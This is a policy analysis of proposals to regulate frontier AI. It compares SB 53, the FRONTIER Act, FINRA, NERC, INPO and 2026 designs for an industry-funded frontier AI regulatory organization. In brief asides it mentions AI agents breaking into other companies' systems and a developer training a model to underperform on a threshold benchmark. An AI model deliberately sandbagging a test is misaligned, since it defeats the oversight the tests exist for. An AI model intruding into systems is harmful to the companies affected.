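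In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend California's SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence. Policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, and those who wait leave the public exposed, so the law requires companies to disclose what they know, and the state can use that information to write better rules later. The report says the result will depend on decisions including which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how the state sorts incident information. It also concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

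Gathering evidence is a sensible purpose for a first law, but it makes the gap in SB 53's incident rules more serious. Such a law should reveal cases of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems, yet developers had no duty to report the first such cases to California. Journalists and the companies' own disclosures supplied the evidence instead.

### Should government set the standards?

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require audits and set a federal minimum for safety frameworks, both of which the 20 organizations that wrote to Senate leaders in September 2026 wanted. But it would also override much of the state law that their letter asked Congress to leave in place. That could be a bad trade for groups that doubt Washington will enforce anything, because they would give up laws already in force for rules that an Under Secretary has yet to write.

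The principle behind the letter is that a company shouldn't decide how much risk other people must bear. An engineer can estimate the chance that a model helps someone make a pathogen, but whether a 1% chance is acceptable is a political question, and the people exposed to the risk have no vote on a company's board. Companies have also weakened their voluntary frameworks under competitive pressure, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

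The practical argument against government standards is that officials know less than developers and move more slowly. A comment period can last as long as the gap between two generations of models. Companies might have to keep passing an agency's test that no longer measures anything useful. Industry groups also objected to the audits and data-sharing in the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner. Some of that is self-interest, but sharing sensitive details of models with more people does create more places to steal them from.

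Defenders of the letter can answer that the government doesn't have to write the tests. Congress could set the acceptable level of risk and leave the methods to CAISI and outside evaluators, who could revise them without a new rule. This would avoid the worst delays, but no bill described here sets that level. The FRONTIER Act leaves the balance between benefit and danger to case-by-case decisions.

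The risk of political control is harder to address. An administration with the power to enforce a good standard could also use that power against a company it disliked, and events in the summer of 2026 showed that the government can already restrict a model without a standard. A statute that required published findings and allowed court review would make such decisions easier to challenge. This gives AI companies a reason to want legislation even if they expect its standards to be strict, and may partly explain why OpenAI and Anthropic have both written some.

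## FINRA and NERC, industry bodies under federal supervision

As an alternative to a government regulator or voluntary norms, Congress can give binding power to a self-regulatory organization. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates stockbrokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the power grid and is supervised by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

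Unlike CAISI, FINRA and NERC can punish companies that ignore their rules. FINRA can expel a broker from the industry, and NERC can fine a utility more than $1 million a day. It is still disputed whether the Constitution lets a private body do this, and federal appeals courts disagree about a similar body that regulates horse racing.

### FINRA's members, board and money

Congress adopted this model for securities in the 1930s. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, wanted the government to keep a "shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" and hoped it would never have to use it, according to an analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Congress was disappointed by the industry's self-policing and in 1975 gave the SEC more power to change the private bodies' rules and review their decisions.

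A brokerage firm that deals with the public must join a registered securities association. Only one has ever existed, as the Sixth Circuit noted in *Smith v. United States Securities and Exchange Commission*. It began in 1939 as the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) and became FINRA in 2007, when it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. FINRA has about 3,200 member firms. A firm that dislikes FINRA's rules can't leave without giving up most of its business, whereas an AI developer can leave the Frontier Model Forum and lose little.

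FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Firms, grouped by size, elect some of the industry governors, so the largest firms can't take every seat. The chairman in 2026, Scott Curtis, was also chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James Financial. The government plays no part in choosing the board, although the SEC can remove a governor for cause.

Members' fees pay for nearly all of FINRA's spending, which is well over $1 billion a year, hundreds of times the Forum's budget. FINRA has thousands of staff. It imposed about $59 million in fines in 2024, down from about $88 million in 2023. In March 2025 it fined two Robinhood companies a total of $26 million, partly for weak controls against money laundering. Its largest fine, $57 million in 2021, was also against Robinhood.

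### One rule, from draft to approval

For more than twenty years, FINRA's rules required customers who often bought and sold the same stock within a day on borrowed money to keep at least $25,000 in their accounts. In October 2024, FINRA's staff asked the public whether the requirement still made sense. The board approved a replacement in September 2025 and FINRA filed it with the SEC. The SEC published it for another round of comments and approved it in the spring of 2026. The new rule took effect on June 4, and firms that need more time have until October 2027. The process took about 19 months from the first request for comments, roughly as long as a government agency might need.

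The law gives the SEC 45 days from publication to approve a proposed rule. The SEC can extend this to 90 days or open formal proceedings, but it must decide within 240 days. If it misses the deadline, the rule counts as approved. An AI statute could copy these provisions so that a slow agency couldn't hold up a safety standard indefinitely.

Objections can change a rule at this stage. When FINRA proposed to simplify its rules on brokers' outside jobs and investments, commenters raised problems, and on May 1, 2026 FINRA responded and filed an amendment. The SEC opened formal proceedings the same day, with comments due by May 27 and rebuttals two weeks later (FINRA, 2026). Some filings take effect at once, such as a fee that FINRA filed in April 2026 to pay for a database of trades, although the SEC can suspend them afterwards.

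The SEC can also change or delete an existing FINRA rule, but outsiders have trouble getting it to do so. In 2021 a seller of variable annuities asked it to delete or amend three arbitration rules that the company said conflicted with federal law, and the SEC refused. In July 2026, five years later, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit held that the SEC had not properly explained its refusal and told it to reconsider, according to Orrick's *D.C. Circuit remands SEC's denial of FINRA arbitration rule challenge* (2026).

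### One disciplinary case

Eric Smith founded a Michigan financial company that owned a FINRA member firm. Smith never registered with FINRA, and argued that registration wasn't necessary for someone who didn't manage the firm's securities business. But between 2010 and 2015 Smith managed three bond offerings, the last of which included misleading statements about the parent company's finances, and personally raised $130,000 from four investors.

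FINRA's examiners discovered this through a routine examination and complaints from investors, and its enforcement department filed a complaint. A panel hears such cases, normally a hearing officer employed by FINRA and two people from the industry, and the losing side can appeal to another FINRA committee. FINRA ruled against Smith on every count, ordered $130,000 in restitution and barred Smith from working with any member firm. The SEC upheld the decision in August 2024.

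The Sixth Circuit then denied Smith's petition. It held that Congress had given FINRA authority over anyone who controls a member firm, including people who refuse to register. In an amended opinion in June 2026, the court added that Smith "may well have been entitled to a jury trial in federal court", but the statute barred it from deciding that question because Smith had not raised it before the SEC. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reads the passage on jury trials as a roadmap for future litigants.

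The process ended more than a decade after the first misconduct. FINRA also cannot sue to collect unpaid penalties. The SEC has to go to court for them, so even FINRA's ordinary penalties depend on the government.

### NERC's standards and penalties

On August 14, 2003, overgrown trees and a software failure in Ohio set off a blackout that cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. NERC already had reliability standards, but they were voluntary. Congress responded with a 2005 law under which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certifies one organization to write mandatory standards. FERC chose NERC, and the first standards became binding in June 2007. They apply to every owner, operator and user of the high-voltage grid, whether or not it belongs to NERC.

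Teams of industry experts draft NERC's standards. Companies and other interested parties then vote in groups, such as large utilities, generators and customers, and a standard normally needs a two-thirds weighted majority to pass. NERC's board, whose members are independent of the industry, adopts the standard and sends it to FERC. FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to produce one on a particular subject, but it can't write or edit the text itself.

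In April 2013, gunmen knocked out 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. The following March, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard on physical security, and NERC did so in May. FERC approved the standard in November 2014 but objected to the word "widespread", which could have excused some important substations from the rules. FERC couldn't delete the word itself and had to direct NERC to remove it, and the corrected standard wasn't ready until 2015.

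An industry vote can also block a standard that FERC has ordered, but NERC's rules let its board step in when this happens. The board used that power in August 2024 for a standard on solar, wind and battery plants.

NERC sets penalties according to how much risk a requirement guards against and how badly the company broke it. In its original table, a minor breach of a low-risk requirement cost $1,000 to $3,000, and a severe breach of a high-risk one cost $20,000 to $1 million. NERC then adjusts the amount for the company's record, its cooperation and whether it reported itself. The legal maximum has risen with inflation to more than $1.5 million per violation per day. The largest penalty came in 2019, when a utility agreed to pay $10 million for 127 security violations. NERC withheld the utility's name, but the press identified it as Duke Energy.

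FERC receives notice of every penalty and has 30 days to review the penalty before it takes effect. It also approves NERC's annual budget, which electricity customers pay for through their bills. FERC therefore has more control over NERC's money than the SEC has over FINRA's, though it has less say in how the rules are worded.

### The private nondelegation doctrine

The Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress and the power to carry out laws to the president. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't hand either power to a private body without real government supervision. Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket* quotes the Sixth Circuit's version of the doctrine. Under that version, a private body may not create law, but it may aid an agency that keeps authority over how the law is carried out.

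The doctrine goes back to two coal cases. A 1935 statute let companies that mined more than two-thirds of the coal agree on maximum working hours with unions representing more than half the miners, and the agreement bound everyone else. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the majority could regulate competitors whose interests conflicted with its own. Under a 1937 statute, boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld this law because the boards worked under the commission, which set the prices.

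The Amtrak cases concerned a body that was harder to classify as public or private. A 2008 law had Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, write punctuality standards with the Federal Railroad Administration. If they couldn't agree, either could ask for an arbitrator. Freight railroads, which own most of the track Amtrak uses, could be investigated if they delayed its trains. The D.C. Circuit struck down the arrangement in 2013 because it considered Amtrak private. The Supreme Court rejected that view in 2015 because the government had created Amtrak, owned most of its stock and chose most of its board.

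In 2016 the D.C. Circuit held that the law violated due process because it let Amtrak help regulate its competitors. It also held that the law could let the arbitrator exercise federal power without a proper appointment. Two years later the court removed the arbitration clause and let the rest of the law stand. Without an arbitrator to break a deadlock, Amtrak could not impose anything the Railroad Administration opposed.

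An AI body would face both problems if the largest developers wrote rules that their smaller rivals had to follow. An agency that could reject any rule would answer much of the Carter Coal objection. A board with a majority of outsiders, like FINRA's, would help with the due process problem.

### Horse racing and the split between the courts

In 2020 Congress gave the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private nonprofit, the power to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises it. The Fifth Circuit held the law unconstitutional in November 2022 because the FTC could only check whether the authority's rules were consistent with the statute and couldn't change a rule it thought unwise. Congress amended the law within weeks to let the FTC change the authority's rules.

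After that, appeals courts accepted the rulemaking but disagreed about enforcement. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit objected that the authority could investigate, charge and punish people before the FTC had any say. The Sixth Circuit thought the FTC had enough control through its new power to make rules, including rules on how the authority conducts its cases. The Supreme Court temporarily put the Fifth Circuit's ruling on hold. In June 2025, after upholding a telephone subsidy program in which a private company helps the government calculate fees, it sent the cases back for both courts to reconsider.

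In December 2025, the Sixth Circuit again upheld the horseracing safety law in *State of Oklahoma v. United States* (2025). Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that the authority lacked "the final say over rulemaking and enforcement", according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). In June 2026, the Fifth Circuit struck down the law's enforcement provision for the second time, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

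Oklahoma and its allies had by then asked the Supreme Court to review their loss. The docket in *Oklahoma, et al., Petitioners v. United States, et al* (2026) shows that the government and the authority received extensions until August 28 to respond. Gulf Coast Racing, a company on the other side of the split, has asked the Court whether the authority's officials must be appointed like federal officers. In September the docket-tracking site Supreme Court Report estimated a 28% chance that the Court would take that case, about seven times the usual rate.

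### Alpine v. FINRA

The closest test of FINRA itself began in 2022, when it sanctioned the brokerage Alpine Securities and ordered it to stop breaking FINRA's rules. FINRA later decided that Alpine had disobeyed and began a fast-track proceeding to expel it. Alpine sued, arguing that a private body couldn't have this power.

An appeal to the SEC normally suspends a FINRA fine but not an expulsion, so Alpine could have been out of business before any government official had looked at the case. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit ordered FINRA not to expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision, but let the rest of the proceeding continue. Judge Justin Walker would have gone further, reasoning that FINRA enforces federal law without the SEC's prior approval.

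On June 2, 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal, which left FINRA's structure intact but open to later challenges (Venable, *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority*, 2025). In April 2026, District Judge Beryl Howell dismissed most of the claims by Alpine and a second brokerage and held that the remaining one, about jury trials, belonged in an appeals court (Bloomberg Law, *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed*, 2026).

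So far, then, FINRA has lost only the power to expel a firm before the SEC has reviewed the case. These cases turn on how closely the agency supervises, which varies a good deal:

| | FINRA, under the SEC | NERC, under FERC | Horseracing authority, under the FTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agency block a new rule? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can it rewrite a rule itself? | Yes | No, but it can order a new one | Yes, since December 2022 |
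| When can it review a penalty? | On appeal, and before any expulsion takes effect | Before the penalty takes effect | After the authority has imposed it |
| Can it enforce the rules itself? | Yes | Yes | The Fifth Circuit says no |

NERC looks weakest in the second row, since the Fifth Circuit first struck down the horseracing law partly because the FTC couldn't rewrite rules. But NERC is probably on safer ground than the horseracing authority was in 2022, because FERC judges whether a standard is in the public interest, not just whether it fits the statute, and can order a better one.

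### Would a FINRA for AI be unconstitutional?

The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, objects to a FINRA-like regulator for AI mainly on the basis of the Appointments Clause. The clause requires the president to nominate federal officers and the Senate to confirm them, though Congress may let the president, a court or a department head appoint lesser officers. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) argues that FINRA's staff write regulations and enforce federal law although none of them was appointed in either way, and that a FINRA for AI would have the same defect. The foundation has made the case against FINRA to the D.C. Circuit in *Kielczewski v. SEC* (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

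Courts have mostly rejected this argument. The clause applies to officers of the United States, and under *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995) a corporation generally counts as part of the government only if the government created it for public purposes and has permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The government doesn't choose FINRA's board. The Fifth Circuit struck down the horseracing authority's enforcement powers but used this test to reject the same claim against it, and the Eighth Circuit followed its reasoning on that claim. PIABA (2023), an association of lawyers who represent investors, also argued in Alpine that FINRA's hearing officers have no significant independent power to make decisions.

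Morgan's argument about the logic of the rule is stronger. Under *Lebron*, Congress can avoid the Appointments Clause by letting an industry choose the directors, which makes the body less accountable than if the president chose them. Berry (2026) makes this argument about the horseracing authority in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*. The Reason Foundation urged the Supreme Court to decide the appointments and delegation questions together in an earlier brief, *Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority v. National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association*. If the Court accepted these arguments, FINRA would have to change, and so would any AI body modeled on it.

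Still, Morgan's conclusion that there can't be a FINRA for AI is a prediction about how the Supreme Court would rule. No court has held FINRA's basic structure unconstitutional. Even if Morgan is right, Congress could have the supervising agency appoint the AI body's board. It did this in 2002 for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private nonprofit that regulates auditors. In 2010, the Supreme Court upheld the SEC's appointment of that board, although it struck down the limits on removing its members. Under that arrangement, the industry no longer chooses any board members, and the president gains influence over the board through the agency.

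The SEC's supervision has another drawback. Smith also raised delegation and appointments claims at first, but dropped them after FINRA told the court that it acts "subordinately" to the SEC. Each such concession makes FINRA easier to defend but harder to distinguish from a government agency. The Cato analysis calls this the federalization of self-regulation, and notes that the appeals and approvals that satisfy a court bring back the delays self-regulation was meant to avoid. An AI body that could stop a product worth billions would face the same problem.

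### How well have they worked?

The worst documented case of capture involved FINRA's predecessor, NASD, which in the early 1990s owned the Nasdaq stock market and regulated its dealers. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published evidence that dealers in many leading stocks avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more and raised investors' costs. The SEC concluded in 1996 that NASD had failed to act on signs of this practice and had let dealers influence it too much. NASD agreed to spend another $100 million on oversight over five years and to give outsiders more seats on its board.

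FINRA and NASD also missed two of the largest frauds in American history. Their examiners regularly visited the brokerage of Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, but did not find the fraudulent investment business he ran alongside it. Allen Stanford sold about $7 billion in fraudulent certificates of deposit. A committee of FINRA's own board found that staff had received credible warnings about him from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005, but some staff thought the certificates fell outside FINRA's jurisdiction. The SEC also had warnings about both men, so having two regulators did not provide two independent checks.

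Ordinary misconduct is a better measure because it is more common. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, that about a third of those were repeat offenders, and that many who lost their jobs over it soon found work at another firm. FINRA's public database made the study possible and also lets customers look up a broker's history. No similar database exists for AI developers' safety records.

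FINRA also runs a Rapid Remediation program, which alerts firms to possible problems so that they can fix them quickly. FINRA says that three checks it added to the program led firms to resolve 602 alerts in 2025, but this is its own figure and gives little indication of how serious the problems were. A similar warning system could work well for AI, where fixing a problem within days may matter more than fining a company years later.

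NERC's main weakness has been its slowness. After a cold snap caused blackouts in Texas in February 2011, staff from FERC and NERC recommended that power plants prepare better for winter, but NERC issued only voluntary guidance. In February 2021 another storm cut power to more than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses, and more than 200 people died. FERC approved mandatory standards that August, and they took effect in 2023. FERC shares the blame for the delay because it could have ordered a standard at any time after 2011. Still, the United States has had no blackout on the scale of 2003 since NERC's reliability standards first became binding, although better equipment and monitoring deserve some of the credit.

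### What they may lobby for

FINRA is a 501(c)(6) organization like the Forum, so tax law doesn't cap its lobbying. Only its educational foundation is a 501(c)(3) charity like METR, though Morgan describes FINRA itself as one. FINRA also receives no appropriations, so the law that keeps agencies from spending appropriated money on lobbying campaigns doesn't apply to it.

FINRA has lobbied for more authority. In 2012 it supported a House bill that would have required many investment advisers to join a self-regulatory organization, and FINRA was the obvious candidate for that role. Advisers objected to the cost and to a regulator with brokers on its board, and the bill never reached a vote. Firms that must pay dues to FINRA may therefore be paying for lobbying they oppose.

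NERC has less room to lobby than FINRA. It may spend the money it collects under the 2005 law only on the functions in that law, and FERC can reject items in its budget. An AI statute could similarly restrict the body to answering legislators' requests for technical advice, so that it could help Congress without building up a lobbying fund.

### INPO, a private body without legal power

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident that March at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Unlike FINRA and NERC, INPO can't impose fines. It also can't close a plant, and it leaves lobbying to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association.

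INPO sends a team of experienced reactor staff, many on loan from other utilities, to each plant roughly every two years. The team watches the operators at work for about two weeks and gives the plant a grade from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but presents them to the utilities' chief executives at a yearly meeting, where the chief executive of a utility with a poorly run plant has to face the others.

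This pressure works because each company has a stake in the others' safety. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of the industry *Hostages of Each Other*. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a serious accident at one plant can require every other reactor's owner to pay more than $150 million toward the damages. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own together, requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums.

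The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, backs up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years without enough effect. Early in 1988, with the reactors still idle, INPO's president sent the utility's board a damning assessment, and the company's top two executives soon left. The board had little reason to ignore INPO's assessment once the NRC had closed the plant.

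American reactors have improved greatly since INPO's founding. They ran at less than 60% of capacity in 1980 and have averaged about 90% since the early 2000s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO deserves only part of the credit, because competition in electricity markets also rewarded reliable plants. INPO and the NRC also both missed damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving about a centimeter of lining to hold in the pressure.

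Frontier developers could copy INPO's visits and grades without waiting for Congress, but the incentives would be harder to reproduce. No law makes one AI company pay for another's accident, no mutual insurer adjusts its premiums to a safety grade, and no federal agency can close a laboratory whose managers ignore their peers. A company might gain from the practices that earned it a poor grade if they let it release models sooner.

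## The proposed frontier AI regulatory organization

A plan to regulate frontier AI through a private body like FINRA went from a law student's article to a draft executive order in about four months of 2026, and then stalled. Google calls such a body a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. In every version, the industry would fund an expert organization that sets safety standards for frontier models under a federal agency's supervision. The versions differ on whether the organization could stop a release and on who decides which companies it covers.

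### From a law student's article to a draft order

In April 2026, Harvard Law School student Mark Thomas argued in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that competition makes developers cut back on safety, because a company that tests for longer releases its models later and loses customers and investors. If one rule bound every rival, no company would be at a disadvantage for following it. He wanted Congress to create a new supervising agency, recognize the Frontier Model Forum as the self-regulatory organization, and require every company above a threshold to join. Under the Forum's rules, a model that scored too high on a test of biological risk would need further tests before release. If the developer released it without them, the Forum could suspend the model and impose fines.

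Google took up the idea in June in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), a white paper that links to Thomas's article and lists FINRA and NERC among the models for a FARO. The same month, the government gave developers a reason to want settled rules. Its export controls led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, and released it to the public after testing with the Commerce Department.

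On July 14, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own version, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He called for an industry-funded standards body that would test frontier models before release, and told Axios he wanted it running by the end of the year. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI*, reported that Sam Altman and Elon Musk called the proposal thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who had generally opposed regulating technology, thought it better than direct government regulation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models.

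Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) carried Bloomberg's report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. Bessent's regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA. It would give Wall Street firms, which worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks, a larger role in setting the standards. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear how the regulator would assess models, who would fund it, and what the SEC would do.

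In late August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had circulated a draft order calling for a self-regulatory organization, but that the order had gone no further. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body without government oversight.

### The designs compared

On July 30, Thomas (2026) published *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, a more detailed design that changed several parts of his April proposal. Too little is public about Bessent's plan to include it in this comparison.

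| | Google, June | Hassabis, July | Thomas, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Companies that have developed a frontier model | Organizations whose models score high enough on chosen benchmarks, once the system is mandatory | Developers with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations |
| Who can change the threshold | The organization or NIST | The organization | The supervising agency |
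| Board | Independent directors and industry | Independent experts, industry and open-source representatives | Independent majority, plus governors elected by the developers |
| Funding | Industry | Mostly industry | A levy on companies that supply computing power |
| Supervising agency | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another | None named | A regulator in Commerce, built from CAISI |
| What it checks | Company procedures first, models later | Cyber, biological and other severe risks, and signs of deception | Developers' practices from training onward, and models, including those for internal use |
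| Voluntary at first? | Not specified | Yes | No, though a voluntary forerunner could come first |
| Does a failed test block release? | No such power specified | Only once passing is mandatory | Yes |
| Foreign and open-weight models | Foreign models must comply; open weights not addressed | Same rules for both | Must comply, but foreign developers get no vote |

Google's version is the mildest in its early years. Until the organization has its own standards, each developer would write its own safety framework and hire an auditor to check once a year whether the developer had followed it. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass every audit. The developer could correct problems before the auditor finished the report, which would go to the organization but not to the public. Before releasing a new model, the developer would also declare that it had followed its framework.

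Hassabis would eventually require frontier models to pass the tests before their developers could deploy them in the United States, but only after the tests had proved "effective and robust". He doesn't say who would judge that or by when. Yoshua Bengio, who had chaired a working group on the EU code, told reporters that he understood the practical case for starting voluntarily but wanted a clear and precise path to a mandatory system. Without one, a developer that expected to fail would have a reason to keep finding fault with the tests.

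Under a threshold based on computing power, a developer knows before training whether a model will use 10^26 operations, and so whether the rules will apply. But a company that trains on a stronger model's outputs may get similar capabilities with far less computing power and stay below the threshold. A benchmark threshold would cover that company, but only if someone tested the model first, and a developer could train its model to do badly on the test. Google and Thomas would start with computing power and later replace it with a measure of capability, which seems sensible because nobody has yet agreed on the benchmarks.

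### Thomas's board

In April, Thomas proposed giving each company a board seat. By July he thought this would make the board too large and make it too easy for individual companies to push rules that mainly hurt their rivals. His revised board has two or three more independent governors than industry governors, whom the developers elect. Terms are staggered and last more than four years, and only the board can remove a member.

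A nominating committee with an independent majority proposes each candidate. The candidate must then win the votes of a majority of the industry governors and, separately, a majority of the sitting independent governors. The supervising agency can veto the choice but doesn't have to confirm it. Since there are no independent governors at the start, Congress would have to name the first ones itself or set up a committee to select them.

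This procedure should produce governors whom the companies respect, but it could also let the companies gain a majority on the board. Suppose the board has seven independent governors and five from industry. Three industry governors can then block any candidate. If they did this while three independent seats fell vacant, the board would have four independent governors and five from industry, and the companies would have gained the majority by refusing to vote. Congress could prevent this by letting governors stay until someone replaces them, or by having the agency fill a seat that stays empty too long, but Thomas proposes neither.

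Thomas also doesn't want a board of famous scientists, whereas Hassabis told Axios that he imagined Turing Award winners on his board. In Thomas's design, technical staff write the rules and the board approves them and settles disputes, so he wants people more like activist investors, who are used to challenging managers. This is probably right for a board that has to tell a company it can't release its product, and the scientists would be more useful on the staff.

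### A rule the agency can write itself

Once the organization has met its minimum legal duties, its members have little reason to write more rules. Thomas would therefore let the supervising agency order the organization to propose a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, as the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can with NERC. If the organization missed the deadline or proposed an inadequate rule, the agency could write the rule itself, as the SEC can for FINRA. Developers would usually rather write a rule themselves than receive one from the government, so the threat should be enough in most cases.

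An agency could also use this power to take over the organization's work for political reasons. Thomas would therefore limit the power to subjects listed in the statute and require public comment, written reasons and court review. The threat's effect also depends on whether the agency is willing to use the power, and the energy commission was unwilling after the Texas blackouts of 2011.

Enforcement staff, separate from the people who design the tests, would audit developers' work from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. If a company contested a finding, the two sides would first try to agree on a fix. Formal cases would go to the organization's board, then to the agency, then to a federal court. The organization would impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, and leave large fines and the suspension of released models to the agency. Each company would also appoint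 safety officers licensed by the organization, and a committee of these officers could warn the board directly about new risks. Officers could lose their licenses for signing off on false evaluations, which would give them a personal reason to resist pressure from managers to rush.

### The levy on computing power

FINRA's members pay for it, and in April Thomas proposed the same arrangement for AI. In July he instead proposed charging the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the charge on to everyone who uses AI. No single developer could then threaten the organization's budget, and users of foreign and open-weight models on American servers would also contribute. Congress would set a minimum and a maximum percentage, and the supervising agency would approve the budget.

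If companies spent $400 billion a year on computing power, for example, a levy of 0.1% would raise $400 million. The organization could pay 200 engineers $1 million each, roughly what Thomas expects good ones to cost, and have half left for computers and other staff.

The levy would only partly separate payers from members, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among the largest suppliers of computing power and also develop models. A developer with its own data centers would pay nothing unless the law treated it as its own supplier. The organization's protection would come from the levy being compulsory, since a company couldn't withdraw its payment after an unwelcome decision. A compulsory membership fee would provide the same protection.

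### Better than an agency?

Advocates of a FARO think it could hire better people than a government agency, change its rules faster, and resist pressure from the president. Thomas concedes that Congress could give an agency the same advantages in pay, funding and speed, but argues that it never has.

Congress has let the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a government agency that supervises national banks, fund itself with fees from those banks and set its own pay above the ordinary federal scale. But its salaries are nowhere near $1 million. A private body would still have an advantage in hiring people who could work for a frontier developer, though it may not need many. The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models on an annual budget of less than $100 million.

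The advantage in speed is less certain. Thomas wrote that a full revision of a FINRA rule often takes a few months, but FINRA needed about 19 months to replace its rule on day trading. Nearly a year of that passed before FINRA's own board voted, so the SEC's review was not the main cause of the delay. A FARO could be faster on small changes. Under Thomas's April proposal, an update to a benchmark would take effect immediately, and the agency could suspend it afterwards. Hassabis would update the tests about every three months at first. Both seem realistic for test methods, but a dispute over how much risk is acceptable would probably take as long in a private body as in an agency.

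To limit delays from close government supervision, the Cato Institute suggests dividing the work among several small bodies. One for cybersecurity could answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, another for biology to the Department of Health and Human Services, and CAISI would set a common minimum. The government would make any decision to punish a company or block a release, or review it before it took effect. Small bodies would be easier to defend in court, but a single general-purpose model would have to satisfy several of them, and they would compete for the same few experts.

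The newest argument for a private organization concerns the president. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, but couldn't remove a private organization's board. This would help against quiet interference, such as a call from the White House asking the testers to be lenient with one company. But the head of the supervising agency would still answer to the president, and in Thomas's design the agency head could reject rules, veto board candidates, refuse the budget and write replacement rules.

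Recent events at CAISI, the core of Thomas's proposed agency, show how exposed that position would be. The administration replaced its first choice as director because he had once worked for Anthropic, and the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, according to Kahn. A FARO would also leave June's export controls in the president's hands unless Congress restricted them. Morgan objects that FINRA lets unappointed people exercise executive power, and that objection grows stronger the further a private board is from the president's control.

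### Six members instead of three thousand

FINRA has about 3,200 member firms, and a FARO would have perhaps a dozen. Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), an opinion piece by Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, supports the idea but argues that having so few members creates a serious risk of capture. FINRA can expel a brokerage without disturbing the market or its own budget. An AI organization would hesitate to suspend one of six companies, because doing so would cut off a product that millions of people and parts of the government use. Brokers can also judge a firm they barely know, but every industry member of an AI panel would work for a direct competitor.

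Thomas replies that a small industry is easier to watch. Bernard Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers, but a dozen AI developers would get the full attention of the agency, the press and one another. He also expects companies to want their rivals examined, because each rule costs some of them more than others. Both points have some force, but companies that expect to be examined next year also have a reason to go easy on a rival this year, and a dozen companies can maintain that arrangement more easily than 3,200 could.

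Elections don't solve the problem either. When thousands of brokerages elect a few governors, most firms have no employee on the board, but if six developers elected five governors, almost every developer could have an employee there.

Some of the companies also own stakes in others. Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI and announced in 2025 that it would also invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. If each of the Forum's six current members had a seat, four of the six directors would come from companies that gain when Anthropic does well. Thomas relies on the independent governors to outvote such blocs. But he accepts that each founding company may need its own seat at first, so the blocs would be strongest while the organization was writing its first rules.

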